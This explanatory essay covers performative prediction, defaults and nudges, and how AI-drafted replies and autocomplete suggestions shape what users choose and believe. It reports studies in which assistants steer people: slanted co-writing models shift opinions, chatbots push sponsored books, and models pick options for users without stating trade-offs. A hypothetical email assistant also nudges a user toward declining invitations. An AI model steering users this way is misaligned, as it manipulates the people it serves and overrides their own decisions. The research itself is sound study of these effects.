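Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, drops it. He assumes that the average outcome is a stable signal, which doesn't depend on the model, plus the model's prediction multiplied by a feedback strength. The second invitation example has this form, with a signal of 0.3 and a feedback strength of 0.5. Three successive forecasts are enough to calculate both numbers. The forecasts 0.3, 0.45 and 0.525 rise by 0.15 and then by 0.075, so the feedback strength is 0.075/0.15, or 0.5, and the signal is 0.45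 − 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3. This calculation recovers people's unprompted behaviour only if their tastes and their responsiveness to forecasts stay the same between rounds.

If the feedback strength exceeds 1, the forecasts from plain retraining diverge. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives more prominence to those with higher predictions. Suppose that people would watch two videos for 2 and 4 minutes if predictions had no effect, and that each predicted minute adds 1.5 minutes of viewing. Forecasts for the first video would start at 2, then rise to 5, 9.5 and so on without limit. Developers often add a penalty on large predictions to stop a model from fitting noise. Hardt proves that a large enough penalty also makes the forecasts settle. In his notation, a penalty of 1 would make them settle at 4 and 8 minutes. People would then watch for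 8 and 16 minutes, twice as long as forecast, but the forecasts would still keep the videos in the right order and proportion.

That is more encouraging than the older theory, but it depends on the feedback being equally strong for everything. Suppose an assistant's users would decline 30% of dinners and 40% of lunches without its forecasts, and the feedback strength is 0.5 for dinners and 0.2 for lunches. Plain retraining settles on decline rates of 60% for dinners and 50% for lunches. The assistant would conclude that its users are keener on lunch, although they were keener on dinner before it started making forecasts. Hardt's equations still converge when feedback is uneven, but no longer to the pattern of the stable signal.

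A harder case is the contrary user, for whom no displayed number comes true. Perdomo and colleagues used the same case to show that a stable model may not exist. If the assistant retrains on this user's replies, its forecasts alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Even when a stable model exists, finding it can be impractical. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reports a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the search is PPAD-complete once εβ/γ exceeds 1 by some margin. The search is then among the hardest problems in a large class that includes finding equilibria in games, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them.

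Farina and Perdomo avoid both difficulties by letting the assistant choose at random among several models. Their result applies to any "no-regret" learning method, meaning one whose average loss over time ends up no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the assistant makes each forecast with a model picked at random from all those the method has produced, the mixture is approximately stable however people respond, and the approximation improves with time. With the contrary user, the assistant might show 49% half the time and 51% the other half. The user then declines half the time, and the assistant's squared error is 0.26, only slightly worse than the 0.25 from a constant 50%, the best single forecast for those replies. They see this as an explanation of why common training methods tend not to produce runaway feedback loops.

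A stable forecast can still be a bad one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) returned to the question from 1954 and showed that developers can always find calibrated public forecasts efficiently if they allow some randomness. It also gave an example in which such forecasts are no more accurate than guessing about a coin toss. In the example, people do almost exactly what the display predicts. If it shows 50% or less, the true rate is one percentage point higher, and if it shows more than 50%, the true rate is one point lower. A calibrated forecaster stays near 50% and has a squared error of about 0.25, whereas announcing 0% or 100% reduces the error to 0.01.

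By this measure, the second forecaster is 25 times better. It earns the score by telling a suggestible population what to do, and it would score equally well whichever answer it announced. So neither calibration nor low error can establish that an assistant understands its users.

### Performative power

*Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of how much a firm can influence the people who use its service. The effect of a change, such as a new way of ranking search results, is the distance between the data a user produces now and the data they would produce after the change, averaged over all users. The firm's *performative power* is the largest effect that any of its available changes could produce.

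In the first invitation example, let the distance be 1 if a person's reply changes and 0 if it doesn't. Starting from an assistant that stays silent, acceptance drafts would change 20% of replies and the more persuasive refusal drafts would change 48%, so the assistant's performative power is 0.48. To measure steering, the comparison has to start from silence, because if the assistant already drafts refusals, the definition measures how much further it could move people from there and doesn't count the 48% it has already moved.

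Performative power also limits what a firm can gain by steering. Under suitable conditions, the performative risk of a model that has only learned from current data exceeds that of the optimal model by at most a constant times the firm's power. A firm with no power can therefore do no better than learn what people already want. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare this to the distinction in economics between a price taker, which has to accept the market price, and a price maker, which can set it.

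Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner also studied a simple market in which people must spend effort or money to change how they appear to a firm's model. A monopoly in this market can have a lot of performative power, and it has more if it personalises its decisions. If two firms offer perfect substitutes, neither has any. The market resembles lending more than email, so the result applies only loosely to assistants. Still, an assistant that remembers years of one person's habits is highly personalised and has no perfect substitute.

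### Effects that build up

In the basic theory, *D*(θ) depends only on the model that is running now, so if developers switched the forecasts off, people would immediately go back to behaving as they did before. This rules out a preference shift by definition. The theory also leaves out how long people take to react. Drivers respond to a route forecast within hours, whereas loan applicants may need years to work out how a bank's model treats them.

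*Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes extensions that add memory. In Brown and colleagues' version, a *transition map* determines the next distribution from both the current model and the previous distribution. In a simple form, a fixed share of the population responds to the model in each period while everyone else behaves as before.

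Suppose that in the second invitation example only a fifth of users respond to the display each month, and the assistant retrains monthly. The share declining rises from 30% to 33% in the first month, then to 35.7% and 38.1% in the next two. It still approaches 60%, but the gap shrinks by a tenth each month instead of by half, and after a year the share is about 52%. A developer who tested the display for a month would measure an effect of 3 percentage points, a tenth of the eventual 30.

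Researchers judge a model in this setting by its long-term performative risk, which is its average loss on the distribution that would eventually emerge if developers kept that one model running. This measure works only if the eventual distribution is the same wherever people started. That seems reasonable for slow reactions but less so for lasting changes of taste. If a winter of refusal drafts made Ruth prefer to stay in, her eventual tastes would depend on which drafts she saw first, and the standard long-term measure would no longer apply. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to cases in which behaviour depends on every model deployed so far, so it could cover her case. But they guarantee only stability, and an assistant can be stable whether or not it has changed someone's tastes.

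### One person is not a population

*D*(θ) describes a population, so the 40% and 60% in the first example could come from very different groups of people. Perhaps 40 people in a hundred are sure to decline and 60 are sure to accept, or all hundred are like Ruth on a day when she is leaning towards going. The retraining theory treats these cases alike, but a draft that overrides 30 firm decisions has a different effect from one that sways 30 people who were wavering.

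Population figures can also hide changes in opposite directions. In the earlier example of a hundred invitations, the draft turned 20 acceptances into refusals and 5 refusals into acceptances. The share declining rose from 65% to 80%, so the distribution map would show a change of 15 percentage points, although the draft changed 25 replies. Performative power would count all 25, because it compares each person's reply with and without the draft before averaging. But nobody can observe both replies to a single invitation, so *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) treats the effect of a forecast as a problem of causal inference.

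One person also produces little data. Perdomo and colleagues' guarantee for real samples requires a fresh batch in every round, and the batch size grows exponentially with the number of features that describe each case. Farina and Perdomo have improved this to polynomial growth, but Ruth may get only thirty dinner invitations a year. The convergence condition also requires the loss to be bowl-shaped in the model's parameters, which is not true of the large neural networks behind current assistants. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a variant that requires the bowl shape only in the model's predictions, which is much easier to satisfy.

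A special case called *outcome performativity* seems closer to Ruth's situation. It assumes that people respond to the prediction they receive, not to the parameters of a model they never see. It also assumes that the prediction changes the outcome but not the features the model uses. For example, a school's forecast that a pupil may not graduate can lead to extra help without changing the pupil's past grades. But one of the features in Ruth's case is her record of replies, and each refusal the assistant causes is added to the record it uses for its next forecast. The second assumption therefore holds for Tom's invitation alone, but not for a year of invitations.

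Researchers have hardly tested any of this on real deployments. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying one model after another and observing the response. Most experiments add a simulated response to an existing dataset. The theorems are sound, but the fact that a particular assistant's accuracy has levelled off doesn't show that it satisfies ε < γ/β.

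The most serious mismatch is that the loss measures only prediction error. Kehrenberg and colleagues call the optimal model "typically more desirable" than a stable one because it has the lowest risk. That is true for whoever is trying to predict well, but in the first example the optimal model moved 48 out of every 100 people away from what they would have chosen.

Fybish and Susnjak use a clearer example, from hospitals, throughout their review. Suppose a model predicts that a discharged patient will soon be readmitted, the hospital arranges extra care, and the patient stays well. The forecast was useful, but it counts as an error. Now suppose another model predicts that a patient will die, the doctors withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. That forecast counts as correct, whether or not treatment would have worked.

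A developer can choose a different loss. In *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, Kim and Perdomo (2022) point out that a loss can reward good outcomes as well as accurate forecasts. For a school that wants more pupils to graduate, the good outcome is obvious. For Ruth, somebody would have to decide how much an evening with Tom is worth to her compared with an evening at home, and her past replies are poor evidence of that if the assistant drafted them.

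## Defaults and nudges: how the easiest option gets chosen

In the first invitation example, half of the people who would have chosen otherwise switched to the assistant's drafted reply, but that figure was invented. The nearest real evidence comes from research on *defaults*, options that take effect unless somebody picks another. According to *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), automatic enrolment in American retirement plans raised participation among new staff from 49% to 86%, even though employees could still opt out.

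Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term *choice architecture* in 2008 for the design of the setting in which people decide, including the order of the options, the defaults and the effort each option takes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) quotes their definition of a nudge, which keeps every option open and barely changes economic incentives. The refusal under Tom's email fits this definition, since Ruth can delete it and type an acceptance instead. If she had to find a setting three menus deep before she could write her own reply, the refusal would hardly count as a nudge.

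### Effort, endorsement and reference point

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) uses an existing framework in which a default can work through ease, endorsement or endowment.

The obvious reason people choose a ready-made option is ease, as in Ruth's one-tap refusal. It also saves thought, because people may check only whether the option is good enough instead of comparing it with others. The programmer who sees "run the tests" in the message box can press a key without considering what else to ask for. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), 50 people who handle email at work compared pairs of scenarios and picked the one in which they would rather have an AI draft. The effort of composing the reply was the only significant predictor of their choices, and urgency hardly mattered. So people most want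 drafts for the replies that are hardest to write, where a draft does the most to make one answer easier to send than the others.

Endorsement means that people read a default as advice from whoever set it, and they follow it less when they distrust the source. Ruth may take the draft as a hint that declining is sensible. A programmer has more reason to take "run the tests" as advice, because it comes from the system that just changed the code.

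Endowment means people treat the preselected option as the status quo, judge the alternatives against it, and weigh losses more heavily than gains. When a refusal to a dinner invitation is already on the screen, accepting can feel like giving up a free Friday. Endowment probably matters less for a suggested command that a programmer has seen for half a second.

Strictly speaking, though, a default takes effect if the user does nothing, so neither the draft nor the command is one. If Ruth ignores Tom's email, no reply goes out. An assistant that sent the refusal at six o'clock unless she cancelled it would be setting a true default. The research on defaults applies most directly to assistants of that kind. It applies to drafts and one-key suggestions only by analogy, and the analogy is closest when Ruth feels she has to answer.

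### How strong defaults are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. Each set compared an opt-out choice, where people got the option unless they refused it, with an opt-in choice, where they had to ask for it. Making the choice opt-out raised uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no.

This figure can replace the invented one if we assume that a default converts the same share of people who would have chosen otherwise, whichever option it favors. The gap between the opt-out and opt-in results then equals that share, whatever people would have chosen without a default. On that assumption, an average default converts about 27% of these people, roughly half the share that the invented assistant converted. If 60 people in a hundred would have accepted an invitation, a refusal draft of average strength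 would turn about 16 of those acceptances into refusals.

The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were clearly positive, ten showed no clear effect and two were negative. Defaults had stronger effects on consumer choices and weaker effects on environmental ones. Jachimowicz and colleagues speculate that this is because people hold their consumer preferences less firmly.

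They also had two coders rate how far each default relied on ease, endorsement and endowment. Defaults that conveyed more endorsement or seemed more like the status quo had larger effects. Ease made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people choose the easiest option. But the studies seldom varied how hard it was to switch, whereas real institutions do. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, but later required a notarised statement. Writing to Tom from scratch takes more effort than ticking a box and less than getting a statement notarised.

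Other research suggests that effort matters more. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* cites an analysis of healthy eating, which found that making healthy food easier to reach worked better than labels or attractive graphics. Although this finding covers only food choices, it makes the role of effort hard to dismiss based on one null result.

### The dispute over nudges in general

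Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021), in *The effectiveness of nudging*, pooled more than 200 studies of many kinds of nudge, from calorie labels to commitment devices. They reported an average effect size of 0.45, later corrected to 0.43, and an effect size of 0.62 for defaults. They also expected about 15% of nudges to backfire.

Their data had too many small studies with large positive results, which usually means that failures went unpublished. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data with a method that fits several models of how studies get published and gives more weight to the models that predict the data well. The average effect fell to 0.04.

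| What the researchers pooled | Average *d* before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults (Jachimowicz and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| All nudges (Maier and colleagues) | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Changes to how a choice is structured, including defaults (Maier and colleagues) | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Information, such as labels and comparisons (Maier and colleagues) | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Help in acting on intentions, such as reminders (Maier and colleagues) | 0.22 | 0.01 |

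Maier and colleagues estimate an effect of 0.12 for structural nudges, but the interval runs from 0 to 0.43, so they call the evidence undecided. They found evidence against any average effect of information and reminders.

Some nudges may work even if the average effect is near zero. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that the correction assumes the true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve. If that curve is centred near zero, nearly half of all nudges must backfire. Yet 91% of the observed effects are positive, so the model fits only if a great many failures are missing. The data would look much the same if most nudges did very little and a few did a lot. A method without the bell-curve assumption gives an average of 0.37 for the positive results, which is useful for judging how strong nudges are when they work but leaves out the ones that backfired.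 In *Meaningless Means #2*, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object to pooling such different interventions at all.

A newer synthesis by Hu and colleagues (2025), which combined 14 meta-analyses covering 1,638 studies and about 30 million people, hasn't settled the argument. *Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that their average effect was 0.27, which survived one correction for publication bias but dropped to 0.004 under another. Structural nudges again had a larger effect than information (0.40 against 0.23), but the difference was not statistically reliable.

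DellaVigna and Linos had better data. Two American "nudge units", teams that test behavioural ideas for government agencies, gave them the results of all their trials, including the failures. In 126 trials on 23 million people, the average nudge raised the desired behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in trials published in academic journals. The typical treatment group had about 10,000 people in the government trials and fewer than 500 in the academic ones, and a trial that small tends to reach statistical significance only if its estimate is large. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

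But their comparison leaves out defaults. Only one of the government trials that otherwise qualified had changed a default, and they excluded that trial to keep the nudges comparable. The 1.4 points therefore come from letters, emails and reminders, and are a poor guide to what happens when an assistant writes Ruth's answer for her.

Defaults should do better because they don't require people to act. A letter about pensions works only if the employee opens it, reads it, agrees with it and fills in a form, and some people drop out at each step. Automatic enrolment works even if the employee never opens the letter. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) is otherwise sceptical of nudges but names defaults as an exception.

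The 0.68 estimate has still not been tested as severely as the broader average. Jachimowicz and colleagues checked for missing studies with an older technique, which suggested that large effects were underreported and raised the estimate to 0.80. They advise caution about their bias tests because the results varied so much. Maier and colleagues give no separate figure for defaults. Defaults do seem to move people more than reminders in many cases, but there is much less reason to expect a 27-point effect from any particular draft.

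### When an AI system does the nudging

Recent trials with chatbots have mostly tested advice. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-week experiment with 233 students in Beijing dormitories. Everyone received a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group also received suggestions tailored by a language model to their habits and past messages. That group's electricity saving rate was 18.3 percentage points higher than that of students who got a text report alone. The saving on hot water was smaller and could have been due to chance.

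The outcome was metered consumption, which is more convincing than stated intentions, although the students copied the readings from a university website themselves. Only 169 students, across three groups, remained in the electricity analysis. Small trials with large effects, like this one, made the older literature unreliable.

Two other experiments on AI advice had different results. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), an AI adviser gave everyone the same recommendation and evidence but fitted its arguments to some users' circumstances. This raised reconsideration from 35.0% to 59.2% but did not detectably change users' ratings of the adviser's quality and trustworthiness, so a developer who relied on satisfaction scores would have missed the effect. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), by contrast, participants decided how much of a possible £97 lottery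 prize to give to a malaria charity, and discussing the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 or another person did not change how much they gave. These preferences may have been harder to change because the decision involved real money and a familiar kind of moral choice.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) compared a search page that ranked sponsored ebooks near the top, a chatbot that put them first, and a chatbot that argued for them. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) reports that across the study's two experiments, with 2,012 participants, people chose sponsored books substantially more often when the chatbot argued for them than when they used the search page. When participants could later swap their book for a dollar, those whom the chatbot had persuaded were not significantly less likely to keep it.

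None of these trials offered participants a finished action they could accept with one tap, so they can't replace the older research on defaults. They do suggest that an assistant that explains its draft could persuade users to accept it, as well as making it easy to accept.

Defaults can also influence the assistant before it influences the user. *Nudging Decision Models* (2026) had three AI models choose between two products. They picked the target product 47% to 49% of the time without a nudge, and 97.5% to 99.9% of the time when it was the default. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) recommends behavioural tests before such models choose on anyone's behalf. If Ruth's assistant books a table on a site that preselects the set menu, it may keep the restaurant's default and present it to her as her own likely choice.

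### Defaults fitted to one person

A mass default is the same for everyone, whereas a personalised default depends on data about the individual. The case for personalising is that fewer people start with the wrong option. Suppose 60% of people would accept a certain kind of invitation. A mass default of "accept" is then wrong for the other 40%. Personalised defaults based on forecasts that are right 80% of the time are wrong for only 20%, so they steer half as many people to the wrong option, if people are equally likely to go along with a wrong default in both cases.

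The advantage disappears if the forecasts are poor. At 60% accuracy, the personalised default is wrong as often as the mass one. This is a realistic worry, because in one consumer-choice experiment in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), language models built to imitate particular people predicted those people's choices with less than 60% accuracy. The advantage can also disappear if people follow personalised defaults more readily than mass ones. Suppose a mass default steers half of the 40% of people it doesn't suit, or 20% of everyone. A personalised default that is right 65% of the time doesn't suit 35% of people, and it would steer more people than the mass default if it steered over 57% of that group.

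Yeung (2016), in *'Hypernudge'*, describes software that keeps revising the choice architecture in response to what people do. Unlike a fixed speed bump, a navigation app revises its route for each driver as the driver and the traffic move. In the same way, the assistant might shorten its draft refusals after Ruth deletes long ones, then start showing them when she is on the train and less inclined to type. Each change is an ordinary nudge, and an auditor who looked at any one screen would see nothing unusual, because the hypernudge is the whole arrangement. Yeung was concerned with software that steers people toward what the choice architect prefers. An assistant's developer may care a good deal whether Ruth uses the draft, even if the developer doesn't care whether she dines with Tom.

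Endorsement and endowment may both get stronger when the default is a prediction of what the user wants. An employee can discount a pension default because the employer has its own interests. But a draft based on Ruth's past replies seems to come from Ruth, and because she has refused before, refusing again looks like the status quo. This is a prediction from the theory that the experiments on defaults did not test.

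*Emotion Beyond Bias* reports that whether a nudge works depends on whether people already wanted the option, not on whether they were told about the nudge. If that holds for drafts, wrong predictions will mainly sway people who have no firm view yet, like Ruth on the train, and a label such as "suggested by AI" will do little to protect them.

The effect of a personalised default is also harder to measure. An employer can measure the effect of a new pension default by comparing staff who joined before and after the change. But an assistant drafts refusals for people who were already likely to refuse. If 80% of them decline, compared with 20% of people who received a draft acceptance, the 60-point gap could be due to accurate forecasting, the influence of the drafts, or both.

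### Weakening the pull of a draft

The most direct remedy is to require an *active choice*. Ruth's email program could show two equal buttons, "accept" and "decline", and write the reply after she presses one. Both answers then take the same effort, and neither looks like the status quo. How much this would reduce steering is uncertain, because Jachimowicz and colleagues excluded studies that compared a default with a forced choice.

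The lost time is easier to estimate. If choosing takes three seconds and Ruth answers 60 emails a day, she loses three minutes, mostly on messages with only one sensible answer. Some people will also put off the decision, and Tom may get no reply. Showing the buttons only for invitations, purchases and other real choices would avoid most of these problems, provided the assistant can recognise those choices.

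An assistant could instead show several drafts, such as a refusal, an acceptance and an offer of lunch. Those three would then take equal effort to send, but a reply the assistant didn't suggest would still take more, and one of the drafts has to come first. Ruth would also have to read all three on a small screen.

Assistants may not offer the alternatives unless their developers make them do so. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested models on 20 choices that depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to take the train or fly with small children. With neutral memories, the models almost never decided for the user. When the memory contained a preference for short answers, one Gemini model decided for the user in 38% of its answers, naming an option without explaining the trade-off. Answering in two stages made this less common, in one condition reducing the rate from 60% to 15% for DeepSeek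 and from 35% to 5% for Gemini. The experiment measured only what the models wrote, so it doesn't show whether users who read the trade-offs choose differently.

There is better evidence for waiting. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) reports four experiments, one of them on a nationally representative sample. Defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly, and a trivial effect or none when they had longer. Ruth read Tom's email and the draft within a few seconds, which is when a default would influence her most. But a delay only helps if she uses it to think about the dinner. If the draft merely appears ten seconds late, she may spend those seconds waiting for it.

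It would be better to hold the draft back until she has said what she wants. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) tested something similar for email on phones. One version generated a whole reply, while another let people respond to individual sentences of the incoming message with AI help. The only significant difference between the two was that users rated the whole-message version faster. They rated both above writing unaided for speed, quality and helpfulness.

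Skipping the question can also waste time. When people asked for a whole reply without telling the AI what to say, they rejected the result and generated another about half the time. If a second attempt takes ten seconds, that adds five seconds on average, about as long as typing "yes, but not Friday". *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this trade-off and notes that people will accept a slightly worse email if it saves them enough work. A rejected draft is a visible failure, but if Ruth sends a refusal she wouldn't have written, skipping the question seems only to have saved her time.

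Asking for input doesn't guarantee that the text will feel like the user's own, either. In *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026), writers who got suggestions based on passages they had highlighted felt less autonomy and ownership than writers whose suggestions drew on the full texts. Even so, an assistant can need very little input to avoid proposing an answer. If it waited until Ruth had typed "I'd love to" or "Sorry", it could finish her sentence and still save her most of the typing.

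## What suggested text and follow-up questions do to users

A suggestion can make one answer easier to send, but it can also give someone an idea before she has formed her own. This could happen to Ruth even if her assistant offers to finish her sentence only after she types "I'd love to". If it suggests "but I'm away that weekend" or "see you at seven", she reads an answer she may not have reached yet. Most of the evidence comes from writing experiments, because researchers can compare what people write with and without suggestions.

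### Words the keyboard expected

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020), in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked 109 people to each caption 12 photographs on a phone. For a third of the captions, the keyboard always showed its three most likely next words. For another third, it showed them only when its confidence in them was high, and for the rest it showed none. The researchers counted the words in each caption that the keyboard would have predicted before the writer typed their first letter. Those words made up 55% of a caption when the keyboard hid its suggestions and 61% when it always showed them.

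So the same software looked six percentage points more accurate when people could see its predictions. The 55% is its accuracy at predicting their unprompted choices, and nobody has that figure for Ruth's assistant. The other six points are a small but real self-fulfilling effect, in which seeing the predictions led people to make the predicted choices.

Captions also became slightly shorter, at 13.9 words instead of 14.6. Arnold and colleagues suspect that suggestions sometimes led people to skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it, and leave out "green". Even so, when participants were asked which keyboard helped most with accuracy, specificity and speed, they picked the one that always showed suggestions 206 times and the one that never did 20 times.

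Suggestions can change the tone of a text as well as its wording. In *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (2018), Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos asked 38 people to each review four restaurants they knew. The keyboard favoured positive phrases for two of the reviews and negative phrases for the other two, although even the phrases in the negative condition were slightly positive on average. Reviews written with the more positive suggestions contained more praise. The difference was about three-quarters of what the researchers would expect if the writer had rated the restaurant one star higher.

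The researchers also asked for a star rating before and after each review. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after the more positive phrases and by 0.10 after the less positive ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People wrote warmer reviews but did not clearly come to like the restaurants more, although a study of 38 people could have missed a small change.

This can happen without anyone deliberately slanting the system. Before their experiment, Arnold and colleagues had trained a keyboard on equal numbers of reviews at every star rating, and its phrases still leaned positive. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave Indian and American writers suggestions from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, without telling it to favour either country. The 118 participants wrote about a favourite food, celebrity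 and festival, and wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Indians who received suggestions wrote more like Americans than did Indians who worked without them, and described their own food and festivals more as an outsider might.

Suggestions seem to have less effect when users already have firm expectations. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions that always went against stereotypes, such as "she" for a president. In some scenarios, these suggestions led to more stories that broke the stereotype. But writers overrode them much more often than stereotypical suggestions, and stories that broke the stereotype did not outnumber those that followed it in any scenario. Similarly, if Ruth has promised Friday to her sister, she will probably delete a suggested "see you at seven."

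### From the text to the writer's opinion

The restaurant reviewers had already eaten the meals, but people may be easier to influence when they are still working out what they think. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested this on 1,506 Americans in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). Each participant replied on an imitation Reddit page to the question of whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided, and the rest had an assistant built on GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. The researchers had instructed the assistant to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

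Judges who rated the replies sentence by sentence found that people using the assistant were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue its side, whichever side that was. Haste explains part of this effect, which was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds but still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes. On average, participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

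The writers then answered a survey about their own opinion of social media. Of those whose assistant had suggested text praising it, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers. Each assistant moved opinion by about a fifth of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.22 and 0.19), less than half the shift in the writing (*d* = 0.5). Among people whose views the suggestions contradicted, more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable, and only about 20% thought the assistant had influenced their argument.

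Because the researchers assigned the assistants at random, the assistants must have caused the difference between the groups. The study didn't measure how long the difference lasted, because people answered the survey in the same session. Unlike Ruth's assistant, these assistants were instructed to favor one side. In early tests, when someone argued strongly for the other side, GPT-3 tended to continue in the writer's direction, as a good forecast would. The researchers had to add a second hidden instruction just before the writer's latest sentence to restore the slant. Their result therefore shows how persistently slanted suggestions influence people. An assistant that only tries to predict Ruth would push her less consistently, except where its forecasts are wrong in the same way each time.

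Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in *Science Advances* in March 2026. They tested issues including the death penalty, voting by felons and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People again moved towards the assistant's position, mostly without noticing, Scientific American reported. The researchers also tried warning people about the bias before and after they wrote, but one of them, Mor Naaman, said that "nothing helped".

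This is another reason to doubt that a label on Ruth's draft would protect her. But the evidence is less independent than it looks, because Naaman is also an author of the 2023 experiment and the study of Indian and American writers. Baumler and Daumé mention a separate study by Dhillon and colleagues that also found that suggestions influenced opinions, especially when the suggestions were a paragraph long.

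### Reading before thinking

A warning may fail because it tells people to distrust a suggestion without giving them back the idea they were about to have. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how people lose that idea. They had 19 people write about social media with a slanted assistant. Right afterwards, an interviewer watched a replay of the session with each participant, pausing at important moments, such as when a suggestion appeared, to ask what they had been thinking.

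Most participants began with their own ideas. One remembered making friends during the pandemic, and another thought of their wife, who had lost friends in political arguments online. But when they paused to compose a sentence, a suggestion appeared within a second or two. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", said one participant, a trained writer, who started typing fast enough to keep the suggestions from appearing.

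When shown a suggestion, people tended to ask themselves whether they agreed with it, which is easier than working out what they thought. Their standard for agreement was low. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong". There are many true things to say about both the benefits and the harms of social media, so a writer can agree with every suggested sentence and still finish with an essay she would not have written on her own.

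People made accepted suggestions their own by shortening them, swapping in words they used more often, or adding examples from their lives. One participant accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people around the world, felt he should explain why he had said it, and then described his own experience. Rejected suggestions sometimes influenced people too. Two participants wrote rebuttals to suggestions they disliked, so the assistant still supplied the topic.

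The writers felt in control throughout because they could refuse or edit anything. One noticed that the text had drifted from the neutral position planned at the start but was comfortable with that, saying "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." Another denied having been influenced because they had turned some suggestions down. Both did have a veto, but it applied only to ideas that appeared on the screen. Two participants came to trust the assistant enough to start accepting sentences before they had read to the end, while three others found it mostly a nuisance.

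To see whether the same thing happened on a larger scale, Bhat and colleagues analysed the logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. Because the analysis reuses that experiment's data, it adds detail to the result but doesn't replicate it. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner, in roughly 250 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The unaided writers' pauses would have brought up suggestions for only 72 seconds if they had been using the assistant, which implies that people with the assistant spent at least 37 seconds beyond their ordinary pauses reading and judging suggestions.

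The researchers also sorted the suggestions and the essays into 20 topics. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a writer would mention it by 3.97. In the text that writers typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If one writer in five would raise cyberbullying without seeing a suggestion about it, about half would raise it after seeing one, and about 29% would do so in text they typed themselves.

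These ratios probably overstate the assistant's influence. Its suggestions continued whatever the writer had just typed, so someone who had already started on cyberbullying would get more suggestions about it, and the text would match them because the assistant had predicted well. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". The comparison between randomly assigned groups is stronger evidence of influence. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than unaided writers did, and people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Chance differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a pattern that follows the suggestions so closely.

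It's unclear how much of this applies to an ordinary email assistant. Bhat and colleagues chose a slanted one because it makes the process easier to see, and they limit their strongest conclusions to systems of that kind. But a suggestion can interrupt the writer whether or not it is slanted. If Ruth pauses after "Hi Tom" and a polite refusal appears, she will probably read it before she has thought about Friday.

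### The next step ChatGPT proposes

Chatbots also suggest ideas by ending an answer with a question or an offer. Suppose Ruth asks ChatGPT whether the restaurant Tom has picked is any good. It answers, then asks whether she would like help declining politely, and she types "yes".

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people go along with such proposals. The researchers recruited 300 regular users in the United States, Germany, Italy, France and Spain, who requested copies of their ChatGPT histories under European data protection law and donated them. Most of these conversations took place before the users knew that researchers would read them, so they are more natural than conversations held in a laboratory. The analysis covers about 135,000 conversations from January 2023 to October 2025, so it provides little evidence about the most recent assistants.

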